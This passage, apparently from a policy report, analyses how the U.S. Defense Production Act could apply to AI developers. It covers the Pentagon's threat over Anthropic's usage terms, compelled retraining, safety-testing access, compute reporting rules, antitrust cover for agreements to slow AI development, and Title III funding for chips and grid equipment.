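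Courts may also want clearer authority from Congress before accepting such a new use of an old law. In the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), Joel Dodge, who had proposed using the Act to build a public cloud, said the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. He expected the government to lose if the case went to court.

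An order to retrain a model would also be difficult to carry out. The government could order Anthropic to do the work but could not stop its engineers from quitting. Removing a model's refusals without damaging its other abilities takes skill, and a judge would struggle to tell whether a disappointing result came from bad faith or from a hard technical problem.

### The Apple iPhone cases

The closest precedent comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI asked courts to make Apple help it unlock iPhones. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the protections against repeated passcode guesses on a shooter's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case in March 2016 after someone else found a way into the phone.

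In a drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge refused to order Apple to help. He wrote that the government wanted him to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". He refused even though the government was not asking for a new product. Apple already had a way to extract data from that phone, which ran an older operating system.

A retraining order would resemble the San Bernardino order against Apple because both require a company's engineers to defeat their own safeguards. But the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that lets courts issue orders in support of powers they already have. Rozenshtein thought the government would be in a stronger position against Anthropic than the FBI was against Apple because the Defense Production Act, unlike the All Writs Act, itself authorizes the government to compel production.

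The facts would be less favorable to the government than in the Apple case. The FBI wanted access to particular phones for particular investigations and said that only Apple could help. The Pentagon wanted a general-purpose model for any future lawful operation, and Hegseth had told Amodei that it had many other suppliers. Section 101(a) covers contracts that are "necessary or appropriate", so having other suppliers would not automatically defeat an order, but it would make the need for the order harder to explain.

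### Are training choices speech?

Anthropic could also argue that a retraining order would violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. A developer decides what its model will say and refuse to say, much as an editor decides what to publish. On this view, an order to train a model that helps with mass surveillance would compel the company to speak.

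In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that the Constitution protects some decisions by social media companies about which posts to show. Several justices doubted that the same protection extends to everything an algorithm does. It is even less clear how the decision applies to a model that generates answers its developer has never seen.

The government could argue that it was buying a tool and had no interest in Anthropic's opinions. On a classified network, Claude's answers go to officials, not the public, and few people would treat its analysis of a satellite image as a statement of the company's values. This reply is fairly strong for military software, but it would be weaker if the government ordered changes to a public chatbot's answers about politics.

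The First Amendment argument is also weaker against an order that only removed contract terms, because the model's answers would stay the same. Anthropic could still object that the order made it sign an agreement that contradicts its principles, but many ordinary laws require companies to accept contract terms they dislike.

The two 2026 court decisions dealt with retaliation rather than compulsion. The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and noted that the company had advocated AI safety for years without reprisal. Neither court needed to decide whether training a model is speech.

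### Access for safety testing

Suppose the Department of Homeland Security wants to know whether a new model can break into power-plant control systems. If the developer already sells access to the model, the department could order that existing service like any other customer and place a rating on the order under a program to protect critical infrastructure.

The contract terms could still be an obstacle, because developers commonly forbid customers to use their models to write malicious software, which these testers would need to try. The department would then be asking for an exception to the usage policy, as the Pentagon was, but most developers would have much less reason to refuse this request.

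An unreleased model is harder for the government to obtain. The developer could say that it does not supply the model to anyone, or that it made it only for its own use. Officials could reply that developers already give the government early access. Before Anthropic made its Mythos model available outside the company, it briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. The Pentagon and cloud providers also test each new Claude model before the military may use it. But letting officials test a model as a courtesy does not necessarily mean offering testing as a commercial service. A signed testing agreement would be much better evidence of such an offer.

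Testers may also want a version without trained refusals, to find out what criminals could do if they removed the refusals. If the developer already has such a version for its own research, it could cite the own-use exception. Otherwise, the government would be ordering a retrained model, with the difficulties that involves.

A testing order would give officials access to the model but no power to delay its release or make the developer fix what they found. If officials only wanted the results of the developer's own tests, they could demand them under Title VII, as the Biden administration did in 2023.

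### A later government that wants more safeguards

A legal theory that let Hegseth remove safeguards could also let a later administration require them. If the president can use allocation "conditions" to delete a ban on surveillance from a developer's contracts, he can presumably use them to add one. The power to order a model with fewer refusals would also let him order one with more. Dodge warned that a government victory, or a decision by Anthropic to give in, could open "a Pandora's box" of government control over private companies.

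Both parties have reasons to worry about the government using the Act to compel AI developers. As Rozenshtein pointed out, Republicans called the Biden administration's reporting requirements for developers overreach. Hegseth then threatened something far more coercive.

However, the precedent would help a later government less than it might hope. The Pentagon wanted to change the terms for a model it would use itself, which is at least a dispute between a buyer and a seller. A government worried about AI safety would usually want to change the models everyone else uses, and a purchase order cannot do that. If officials ordered a version of Claude that never helped with hacking, Anthropic could deliver it and keep selling the ordinary version to the public.

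To change the public version, Commerce would have to issue a directive forbidding the company to supply the model without certain safeguards. Officials would have to connect the directive to a shortage, as they would to stop a training run. A developer that did not want the safeguards could also make the same First Amendment argument that Anthropic could make for keeping them.

### A threat without an order

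An official can put pressure on a company without a good legal case. Baker wrote that having a power available can be enough to get a result through consultation. Rozenshtein applied this to the Anthropic dispute and suggested that the legal uncertainty might help Hegseth, who only needed the threat to be credible.

A threat also avoids the procedures that protect a company from a bad order, and it gives a court much less to block. Under a DO order, Anthropic would have had 15 working days to answer. Hegseth gave the company three days and did not have to name a program or put anything in writing. Bullock thought a developer that received a formal order would most likely comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court to block the order.

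Hegseth's other threat, the supply chain designation, was probably more frightening. The fine in section 103 of the Act is small, but Anthropic later told the D.C. Circuit that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in canceled contracts. Anthropic could also expect to lose business to competitors if it held out, because Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to supply its model for classified work.

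Anthropic refused anyway. OpenAI announced a classified contract the day after the designation. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but said that its system would not be used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Endrias and Rozenshtein noted that these limits might restrict little, because OpenAI had tied them to laws and policies that the government can change.

Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim criticized the threat the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Warren said Congress had not passed the Act to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies". The senators warned that using it this way would destroy bipartisan support for a strong Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically.

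The threat to use the Act also damaged the government's case in California. To justify an order, officials would have had to say that the country's defense needed Claude. Three days later they were calling its maker, Anthropic, a danger to national security. The judge cited the abandoned threat as evidence that the Pentagon did not believe Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

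## What do the Act's surveys and voluntary agreements add?

Commerce cannot divide scarce accelerators fairly among cloud companies unless it knows how many each company has. Section 705 of the Act lets the government demand this information from industry. Section 708 lets competing companies make agreements under government supervision and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. This defense could matter to AI developers who want to slow down together, because an agreement among rivals to delay their products may be illegal.

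### What officials may ask

Under section 705, the president can require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their books and premises, and question people under oath. He has delegated this power to the Secretary of Commerce, as Levin told Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally uses it to survey an industry about its suppliers, production, employment and research. In January 2024, for example, it began asking American companies where they bought older types of computer chips.

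Congress limited the survey power to information that officials need to enforce or administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Before starting an inquiry, officials must define its scope and purpose and check that no government agency already has adequate data. A survey of U.S. AI compute would easily meet these conditions.

A company can ask the government to keep its survey answers confidential. Officials may then disclose them only if the president determines that secrecy would be against the interest of national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule risks a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

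A company that willfully refuses to answer faces the same maximum penalty. If it ignores a subpoena, the government can also ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt.

### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden applied section 705 to AI in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 told Commerce to collect reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These are general-purpose models that could be good at dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Developers had to report:

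- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from interference;
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they guarded them against theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

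Biden's order set the threshold for a model at 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The general threshold was nearly 17 times the computation required for the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

The threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the theoretical maximum of 100,000 Nvidia H100s. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Real training runs are less efficient, and at 40 percent of the maximum the same number of operations would take about a month.

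The Commerce Department sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Three days later, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the government would begin requiring the companies' safety test results. In September the department proposed a rule that would have made the survey a regular requirement (Federal Register, 2024).

### What developers would have filed each quarter

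The proposed rule would have required companies to email the Bureau of Industry and Security about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any new cluster above the threshold, that they had started or planned for the next six months. Reports would have been due by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October.

The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days. The company would have had 14 days to complete an inadequate answer and seven days to clarify a complete one. If it had nothing more to report, it would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

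The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds and that new respondents would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. This is a small burden for companies that spend billions of dollars on data centers. The bureau was more concerned about security, because its files would have shown where the largest clusters were and how developers guarded their models. It called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

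The rule covered American companies' foreign branches, so an American developer could not have avoided it by training abroad. But a foreign developer that rented an American cluster would not have had to report its training run. Officials would have learned about the cluster from the cloud company, but not necessarily what the customer was doing with it.

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, questioned the use of compute thresholds. Compute is easy to measure but an imperfect sign of danger, since a developer with better methods or more specialized data can get the same abilities from a smaller training run. The rule's definition of training included fine-tuning, but not the extra compute a company could let a finished model use for each answer to make it more capable.

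The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Commerce had not finalized it when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

Trump's decision ended the instruction to collect the reports but left section 705 in place. Commerce could therefore send developers another survey without a new executive order on AI.

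It is unclear whether Commerce is surveying AI compute now. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (July 2026) reported that Trump had not used the Act as Biden had, and that his administration described its own arrangements with developers as voluntary. But Commerce could send a questionnaire to a dozen companies without announcing it.

### Had the survey become a regulation?

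Like Republicans, the AI industry saw Biden's use of the Act as overreach, Axios noted. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, pointed out that Biden had used a Cold War law to impose requirements on AI models.

A survey usually describes an industry at one point in time. Biden's order required developers to keep reporting because their models might be dangerous, and the proposed rule added fixed deadlines and a list of safety questions. That looks much more like bank supervision than a study of manufacturing capacity, and Congress had never voted for such a system for AI.

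The wording of section 705 is a good answer to the complaint about quarterly reports. Congress let the president collect information "by regulation" and require "the keeping of such records", which suggests that the duty can continue for some time. AI also changes quickly, so surveys every few years would leave officials with old information.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also had to explain why the military needed safety test results. It argued that defense companies were already putting AI into aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know whether the most capable models were reliable and hard to hack. It also wanted defense companies to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

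This is persuasive for a model that a missile maker plans to use. It is weaker for a consumer chatbot that no defense company has bought, although officials could say they need to know what an enemy could do with it.

The proposed rule would have required developers to report test results, but it would not have let officials delay a training run or reject a model's safeguards. The legal case for it was therefore fairly strong. Companies still had reason to worry that the questions would expand, because the bureau had not limited them to the listed topics. No court ruled on the dispute before Trump revoked the order.

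### What an allocation order would need

Suppose Commerce needs 60,000 accelerators from four cloud companies that own 500,000 between them, but it wrongly believes they own only 400,000. It will ask each company for 15 percent and take 75,000, which is 15,000 more than it needs. Those 15,000 would come from the companies' customers.

Under the 2024 rule, officials would have learned where the biggest clusters were and received notice of many large training runs, but they would not have routinely learned which customers had rented the accelerators, when those customers' contracts ended or which jobs could stop safely. Commerce could have asked for those details in follow-up questions, and it would need them to predict how an allocation order would affect hospitals or smaller companies.

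The quarterly schedule would have worked best for runs that developers planned well ahead. If a developer reported in April that it would start training in September, officials could have had its answers by early summer. But a developer that decided on 20 April to start a 60-day run on 1 May would have finished by the end of June and first reported the run on 15 July. Officials worried about that run would have needed to send a subpoena with an earlier deadline.

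Section 705 is due to expire with most of the Act on 11 December 2026. It allows the president to collect information for two years after the Act ends, but the expiry clause does not exempt section 705, so a company could argue that this power ends when the section expires.

### How section 708 works

The government can use section 708 when it wants competitors to cooperate on something that supports the national defense. The main steps are:

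1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs.
2. An official acting for the president consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days ahead, and gets the attorney general's approval to talk to the companies.
3. The companies draft an agreement at meetings that a government official chairs. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and keeps a full transcript. The public can attend unless the subject is confidential, as trade secrets and classified information are.
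4. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The attorney general must also find that nothing less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose.
5. The companies carry out the agreement under government supervision and let officials inspect their records. The agreement lasts five years unless officials renew it or end it early.

In return, the companies get a defense against federal and state antitrust claims. To use it, a company must prove that it followed the rules and acted within the agreement's scope. It loses the defense if its opponent shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law. In an emergency, a company also has a defense if it broke a contract mainly because it was carrying out the agreement.

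No court has published a decision on how far this protection goes, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. A company's lawyers therefore have to rely mostly on the statute and the wording of the agreement.

### The pandemic agreement and recent uses

In March 2020 President Trump gave the homeland security and health secretaries authority to use section 708 against COVID-19. The Federal Emergency Management Agency then sponsored an agreement that let makers and distributors of medical supplies plan together who would produce scarce equipment and where it should go. A more detailed plan for masks, gloves and other protective equipment followed in December.

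The main agreement took effect on 17 August 2020, nearly five months after Trump delegated the power. By then the worst of the spring shortages had passed.

The Justice Department had moved much faster on its own. On 4 April it told five medical distributors that it did not intend to challenge their cooperation with the emergency agency. But such a letter describes only the department's plans and does not stop customers or state governments from suing.

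President Trump has approved the use of section 708 twice in his second term, for nuclear energy and for munitions. Michael Cadenazzi, a senior Pentagon official, said the department wanted suppliers to "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). The government was trying to increase production in both cases, whereas an agreement to slow AI development would have the opposite purpose.

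### The developers' proposals and antitrust law

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build ways to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). A company that slowed down alone would risk losing business and letting a less careful rival take the lead.

Amodei made a more detailed proposal in September. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on development, possibly including caps on training compute. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* noted that he expected some of this to need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

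The legal risk is serious because courts ordinarily treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal without considering their reasons for it (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Even a court that considered the reasons might not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

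Felstead compared the antitrust risks of several ways of pausing. A company that decides for itself to stop after a bad safety test has little to fear, because it has made no agreement. If several companies promise to stop whenever one of them fails a test, the risk is much greater. They could reduce it by each signing a separate contract with an independent auditor, but one company's failure would still hold back the others.

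Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers to the companies' AI services filed a proposed class action on 18 September. The subscribers claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported Amodei's proposal. They do not object to each company slowing down on its own.

Section 708 would not help the companies in this lawsuit. Its defense covers steps toward an agreement that the government has initiated, and the executives were responding to a competitor's essay.

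### Sharing safety work

Companies can often share safety research without section 708. Just Security noted that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. If one developer warns the others about a new way to get past a model's safeguards, customers benefit and the companies still compete.

Closer cooperation is more doubtful. Lawfare gave the example of work that requires access to a competitor's unreleased models and private safety research. That access would help engineers find a dangerous flaw, but it could also show them when a rival plans to release its product and what the product will be able to do.

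The ordinary ways to reduce this risk do not suit urgent work. Antitrust agencies can take months to review a company's plan, as Just Security pointed out. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection for joint research, but companies usually need a formal arrangement to qualify. According to Mondaq, Section 708 gives stronger protection and requires more openness.

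Section 708 therefore seems best suited to regular exchanges of sensitive security information, such as details of an attack on a developer's systems. The Department of Homeland Security could sponsor such an agreement as critical infrastructure protection. It would have less reason to sponsor an agreement to share ordinary research papers, because the attorney general would have to find that the companies could not reasonably share them without one.

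### Could developers agree to slow training?

Few people appear to have argued directly for or against using section 708 to slow AI development. Felstead suggested clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies or a law requiring developers to stop at certain danger levels. The companies sought a broad new exemption from Congress and regulators, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators tried to put an exemption in the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

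The wording of section 708 leaves room for an agreement to slow down. An agreement has to "help provide for the national defense", but Congress did not require it to increase production. Unlike with an allocation order, officials would not need to show a shortage of accelerators. They could again argue that a delay would give operators time to protect critical infrastructure.

The attorney general's finding would be harder to make because he would have to explain why the government could not reasonably achieve the same purpose by putting independent evaluators in each company or having developers share information about security flaws. The government would have a better case for a six-month delay tied to a specific weakness than for a general agreement to develop AI more slowly.

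Suppose three developers agree not to start a training run above 10²⁷ operations until an independent evaluator has tested their latest models for hacking ability. The agreement would have to name the test, the passing score and the person who decides when training can resume. These details would help prove that the companies had restricted competition in an ordinary antitrust case, but under section 708 they would help the companies show that they had stayed within an approved agreement. Section 708 would not protect the companies if they also agreed to raise subscription prices while they waited.

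Developers would also want to know whether their rivals were keeping the agreement. Participants must let officials inspect records related to it, and the government could use section 705 to ask for more. Officials could check a developer's training records without showing its trade secrets to the other companies, but they would need enough technical expertise to understand them.

A developer could still refuse to join, and section 708 would not require foreign companies to slow down. The antitrust defense applies only under American law, so companies might need separate approval in Europe.

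Critics of the companies' exemption request would probably distrust such an agreement. According to Law360, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by large companies to keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. A developer that already has the best model may gain from a rule that makes everyone else wait.

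Section 708 provides some protection against this. Participants must be reasonably representative of the industry, and the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission must monitor the effect on competition. These requirements make Section 708 safer than a broad, unsupervised exemption, but small developers could still have trouble influencing an agreement that the largest companies helped write.

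For now, the main obstacle is political. Companies cannot start a section 708 agreement themselves, and President Trump has dismissed fears that AI will destroy humanity as a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin safety work. Each company can slow down or admit outside evaluators on its own, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators.

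A later administration could try using section 708 for voluntary agreements even if Congress lets most of the Act expire. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the section among the few provisions with no expiry date. But the Act's definition of "national defense" would lapse, so companies might want Congress to restore it before relying on an agreement that delayed their most valuable products.

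## How does Title III funding work, and how much money is there?

Title III can pay for new capacity, while priority ratings and allocation orders only redistribute existing capacity. Companies take part voluntarily, so Title III raises fewer legal problems than Title I, and its main limit is the budget. Congress gives the DPA Fund a few hundred million dollars in an ordinary year, while a leading chip factory costs roughly $20 billion.

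### The tools in sections 301 to 303

| Tool | What the government does | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee (section 301) | Promises to repay a private lender if the company cannot | A bank lends to a new transformer factory |
| Loan (section 302) | Lends its own money | A memory maker borrows to expand an American plant |
| Purchase (section 303) | Buys goods for its own use or for resale | An agency stocks spare substation equipment |
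| Purchase commitment (section 303) | Promises to buy future output | A company builds a cooling-equipment factory because it is sure of a buyer |
| Grant (section 303) | Pays part of the cost of new production | A packaging company adds a line that joins processors to memory |
| Equipment installation (section 303) | Buys machines and puts them in a public or private factory | A small supplier gets test equipment it could not afford |

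A given budget can support more in loans and guarantees than in grants, because Congress has to set aside the full amount of a grant but only the expected loss on a loan or guarantee. For example, a draft defense bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would provide $216 million for a Pentagon lending program separate from Title III, which could support up to $2.16 billion in loans.

Officials have seldom used sections 301 and 302 in recent decades. In the best-known attempt, a federal lending agency announced in July 2020 that it planned to lend Kodak $765 million to make drug ingredients. The agency put the loan on hold within two weeks, after allegations of improper trading in Kodak's shares, and never issued it. Most Title III projects rely on section 303.

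Title III can support only "domestic sources", which the Congressional Research Service describes as businesses in the United States or Canada and, in certain circumstances, Australia or the United Kingdom. Officials could use it to help Micron expand in the United States, but not at its plants in Taiwan or Japan. This seriously limits Title III's use for AI chips, although paying for American production is also the best way around the foreign bottlenecks that a priority rating cannot fix.

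### How a purchase commitment works

Suppose a company has designed a $5,000 monitor that warns a utility when a transformer is about to fail. The company needs money to build a factory, but banks will not lend until it has orders, and utilities will not order the monitor until they have seen it work.

The Energy Department promises to pay $5,000 each for any of the first 10,000 monitors that the company cannot sell to someone else. The government can spend at most $50 million. If private buyers take 7,000, the government buys the other 3,000 for $15 million. If they take all 10,000, the government pays nothing and the country still has the factory.

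The government could install its 3,000 monitors at federal dams and military bases, or resell them. If it resold them all for $3,000 each, the project would have a net cost of $6 million.

A $20 million grant for the factory would cost less than the purchase commitment only if private buyers took fewer than 6,000 monitors. With a grant, the government would also lose its money if the factory never worked, whereas under the commitment it pays only for finished monitors. But a company with no savings may be unable to wait that long to be paid, and would then need a loan or grant as well.

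Officials have to set the price carefully, because a company has little reason to look for other customers if the government's price is as good as the market's. They also must have the full $50 million available when they sign, even if they expect to spend much less, because federal agencies generally may not promise money that Congress has not provided.

### The findings and the $50 million threshold

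Before using section 303, the president must determine that:

- the item is essential to the national defense;
- American industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without the government's help;
- the planned support is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

The president has to make this Title III determination himself, though he can let an agency carry it out. For loans and guarantees, he has delegated the findings to agency heads, who must also find that the company cannot get credit on reasonable terms and is likely to repay.

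The requirement about timely supply would be the main obstacle to subsidizing ordinary accelerators. They are scarce, but the largest cloud companies already spend far more on data centers each year than Congress has ever put into the DPA Fund, so Nvidia and TSMC have reason to expand production without a federal grant. The required finding would be easier to make for advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory, since American factories produce little of either.

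The president must also notify the responsible House and Senate committees of a shortfall before using section 303 to correct it. If the government's total support for one shortfall would exceed $50 million, the committees must get notice of that too, and Congress must pass an act authorizing the support. Loans and guarantees above $50 million need only the notice.

The commitment to buy 10,000 monitors would just fit under the threshold. But if the government had already spent $10 million on the same shortfall, it could commit to buying only 8,000 without an act of Congress.

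The threshold does little to limit spending, because the president can waive both it and the section 303 findings. He can do so during a national emergency that he or Congress has declared, or whenever he determines that action is necessary to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. President Biden used the waiver in February 2023 for certain supply chains, and President Trump used it in all five energy determinations of April 2026. A president who wants to spend $500 million on transformer factories is therefore limited more by the available money than by the need for another authorization. The House bill to renew the Act, H.R. 7688, would abolish the waiver.

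### What Congress has provided

Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. Five laws account for that much by themselves:

- $10 billion in the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, for the pandemic;
- $1 billion in the CARES Act of 2020, also for the pandemic;
- $1 billion in the reconciliation law of July 2025, Public Law 119-21;
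- $600 million in a 2022 law on aid to Ukraine;
- $500 million in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022.

Annual defense bills have added several hundred million dollars a year. But the total is a poor guide to what Title III could spend on AI or electricity now, because the $10 billion was for medical supplies and expired in September 2025. The law firm Pillsbury used a narrower count and found that Congress put at least $4.4 billion into the DPA Fund for Title III between fiscal 2020 and 2025, or about $730 million a year.

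The annual amount has fallen since fiscal 2024, when it was $588 million. The Pentagon budget table *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit P-1* (2026) lists $495.8 million for fiscal 2025 and $321.9 million for fiscal 2026. The Pentagon also planned to use the $1 billion from the 2025 reconciliation law in fiscal 2026, which would bring that year's total to $1.32 billion.

Officials cannot save indefinitely for a large project. At the end of each fiscal year, the DPA Fund may keep no more than $750 million in uncommitted money from earlier years, and the rest goes back to the Treasury. If the fund had $900 million left from earlier years, it would lose $150 million. Money that Congress appropriated during the year just ending does not count toward the limit.

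In 2024 the Pentagon asked Congress to raise the limit to $1 billion. A higher limit would help with factories, which can take more than a year to plan and negotiate, but it would matter only if Congress put more money into the fund.

### The $30.4 billion request

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act, more than twice what the five laws provided. The request included $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic and critical materials, and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. Chip factories use some of the same chemicals and materials, so part of the money could have helped the AI supply chain. The Pentagon separately asked for $46 billion for its own AI infrastructure.

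Only about $400 million of the $30.4 billion was in the regular budget. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the other $30 billion was mandatory funding, which Congress would have to provide through the reconciliation bill.

The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* proposed $48.7 billion for critical minerals. Of that, $6.4 billion would have gone through the Act and $24.3 billion, or half, through a different program for strengthening defense suppliers.

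On 18 November, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said it was still an "open question" whether enough Republicans would vote for the reconciliation bill (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*). The next day, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reported that many Republicans did not want to spend their last days in power adding to the national debt. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so Republicans cannot simply try again next year. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, said there was "no path forward" for the bill (Defense Daily, *No Path To Defense Reconciliation, Including GOP’s $350 Billion, Coons Says*).

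Congress could still put some of the money into an ordinary spending bill. Senators moved nearly $69 billion into the regular budget. The largest share is for munitions, according to *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the proposal, so it is unclear how much, if any, would go to Title III. The House draft from June provides $552.8 million for Title III, which is 72 percent more than the regular amount for fiscal 2026 but less than 2 percent of the Pentagon's request.

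The senators also objected to paying for factories with one-time money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argued that companies invest when they can count on steady orders, and that moving long-term purchases out of the annual budget makes them less sure of those orders. It also noted that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon and other agencies had committed only half of the law's money.

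This criticism applies well to purchase commitments, because a company that builds a factory this year needs to know that its buyer will still have money when production starts. It applies less to a single equipment grant, though a company with a grant may still hesitate to hire hundreds of workers if it expects federal support to disappear.

For now, the stopgap law funds most programs at their fiscal 2026 levels, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*. At that level, Title III would get new money at a rate of about $322 million a year. Congress has to act again by 11 December, and the White House said the next stopgap could run through 31 March, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on 30 November. Republican leaders have suggested adding defense money to it, but some Democrats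 will not support any extension that lets the administration keep funding the war with Iran.

### The April 2026 energy determinations

President Trump's five April determinations are the most important recent use of Title III for AI, although they are about energy.

| Determination | What it covers | How it could help power a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Grid equipment | Transformers, high-voltage transmission parts, substations and their suppliers | Shorter waits for a grid connection |
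| Large-scale energy infrastructure | Engineering, site preparation, permitting work and early financing | Money to plan a power plant before investors will pay for it |
| Natural gas | Pipelines, processing, storage and export terminals | More fuel for gas plants, except where the gas is exported |
| Coal and baseload power | Coal supply chains and power plants that can run around the clock | Older plants stay open longer |
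| Petroleum | Production, refining, pipelines and storage | Little, apart from fuel for backup generators |

The grid determination is the most relevant to data centers. It describes the supply of transformers and related equipment as "dangerously limited", according to ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*. Under section 101(c), the government can move one buyer's transformer order ahead of another's. With Title III money, it could help a manufacturer build a second factory, which would eventually shorten the wait for both buyers. But the factory would take years to build, too late for a data center that needs power next summer.

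The determination on large-scale infrastructure is the broadest because it covers the planning stage, when many energy projects fail. The Federation of American Scientists saw it as a catch-all for anything the administration wanted to support. But it thought wind and solar would probably be excluded, because the president based the determination on an emergency declaration that described "intermittent" supply as a problem. If so, data-center owners who want solar panels and batteries, which they can often install faster than a gas plant, are unlikely to get help.

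None of the five determinations came with money. ENR noted that when President Trump issued them, the Energy Department had not named any projects, announced any awards or set a timetable. Biden's heat-pump program under the same section, by contrast, had $250 million and application deadlines.

The Federation of American Scientists identified three possible sources for the money: what remained of the $1 billion from the 2025 reconciliation law, the regular fiscal 2027 budget, and the new reconciliation bill. Congress has not passed either of the last two. The Energy Department also had $375 million from fiscal 2026 for transformers and grid equipment, but Congress did not provide it under the Act. The federation thought the department could use it for planning and analysis. It is unclear whether any company has received Title III money under the determinations since April.

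The Energy Department can also help without using the Act. In October 2025, its loan office guaranteed $1.6 billion in borrowing by the utility AEP to upgrade transmission lines in five states, about five times the DPA Fund's regular appropriation for fiscal 2026.

### Why money does not settle local opposition

Less than three months after the determinations, New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the state's one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that AI companies use. Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*, used the moratorium to argue that equipment is only part of the problem. Hochul said in her order that the pause would protect New Yorkers from paying for power lines built for customers who might never arrive.

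The risk to other customers is easiest to see in PJM, the regional electricity market that serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Companies plan to build data centers there that would use 48.5 gigawatts, about 30 percent of the region's peak demand in the summer of 2025. But some developers apply to several utilities for the same project before choosing a site, so the forecasts may count the same data center more than once.

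PJM pays power plants up to three years in advance to be available, so a demand forecast can raise bills before anyone builds anything. These payments totaled about $16.4 billion in the auction for 2027–2028. PJM's independent monitor estimated that they would have been $6.5 billion lower without data centers, and that data centers not yet running accounted for $6.2 billion of that difference. As Sofi cautioned, data centers alone did not cause the high price, since the estimate largely holds the supply of power plants fixed. Price limits also affected both the real auction and the estimate.

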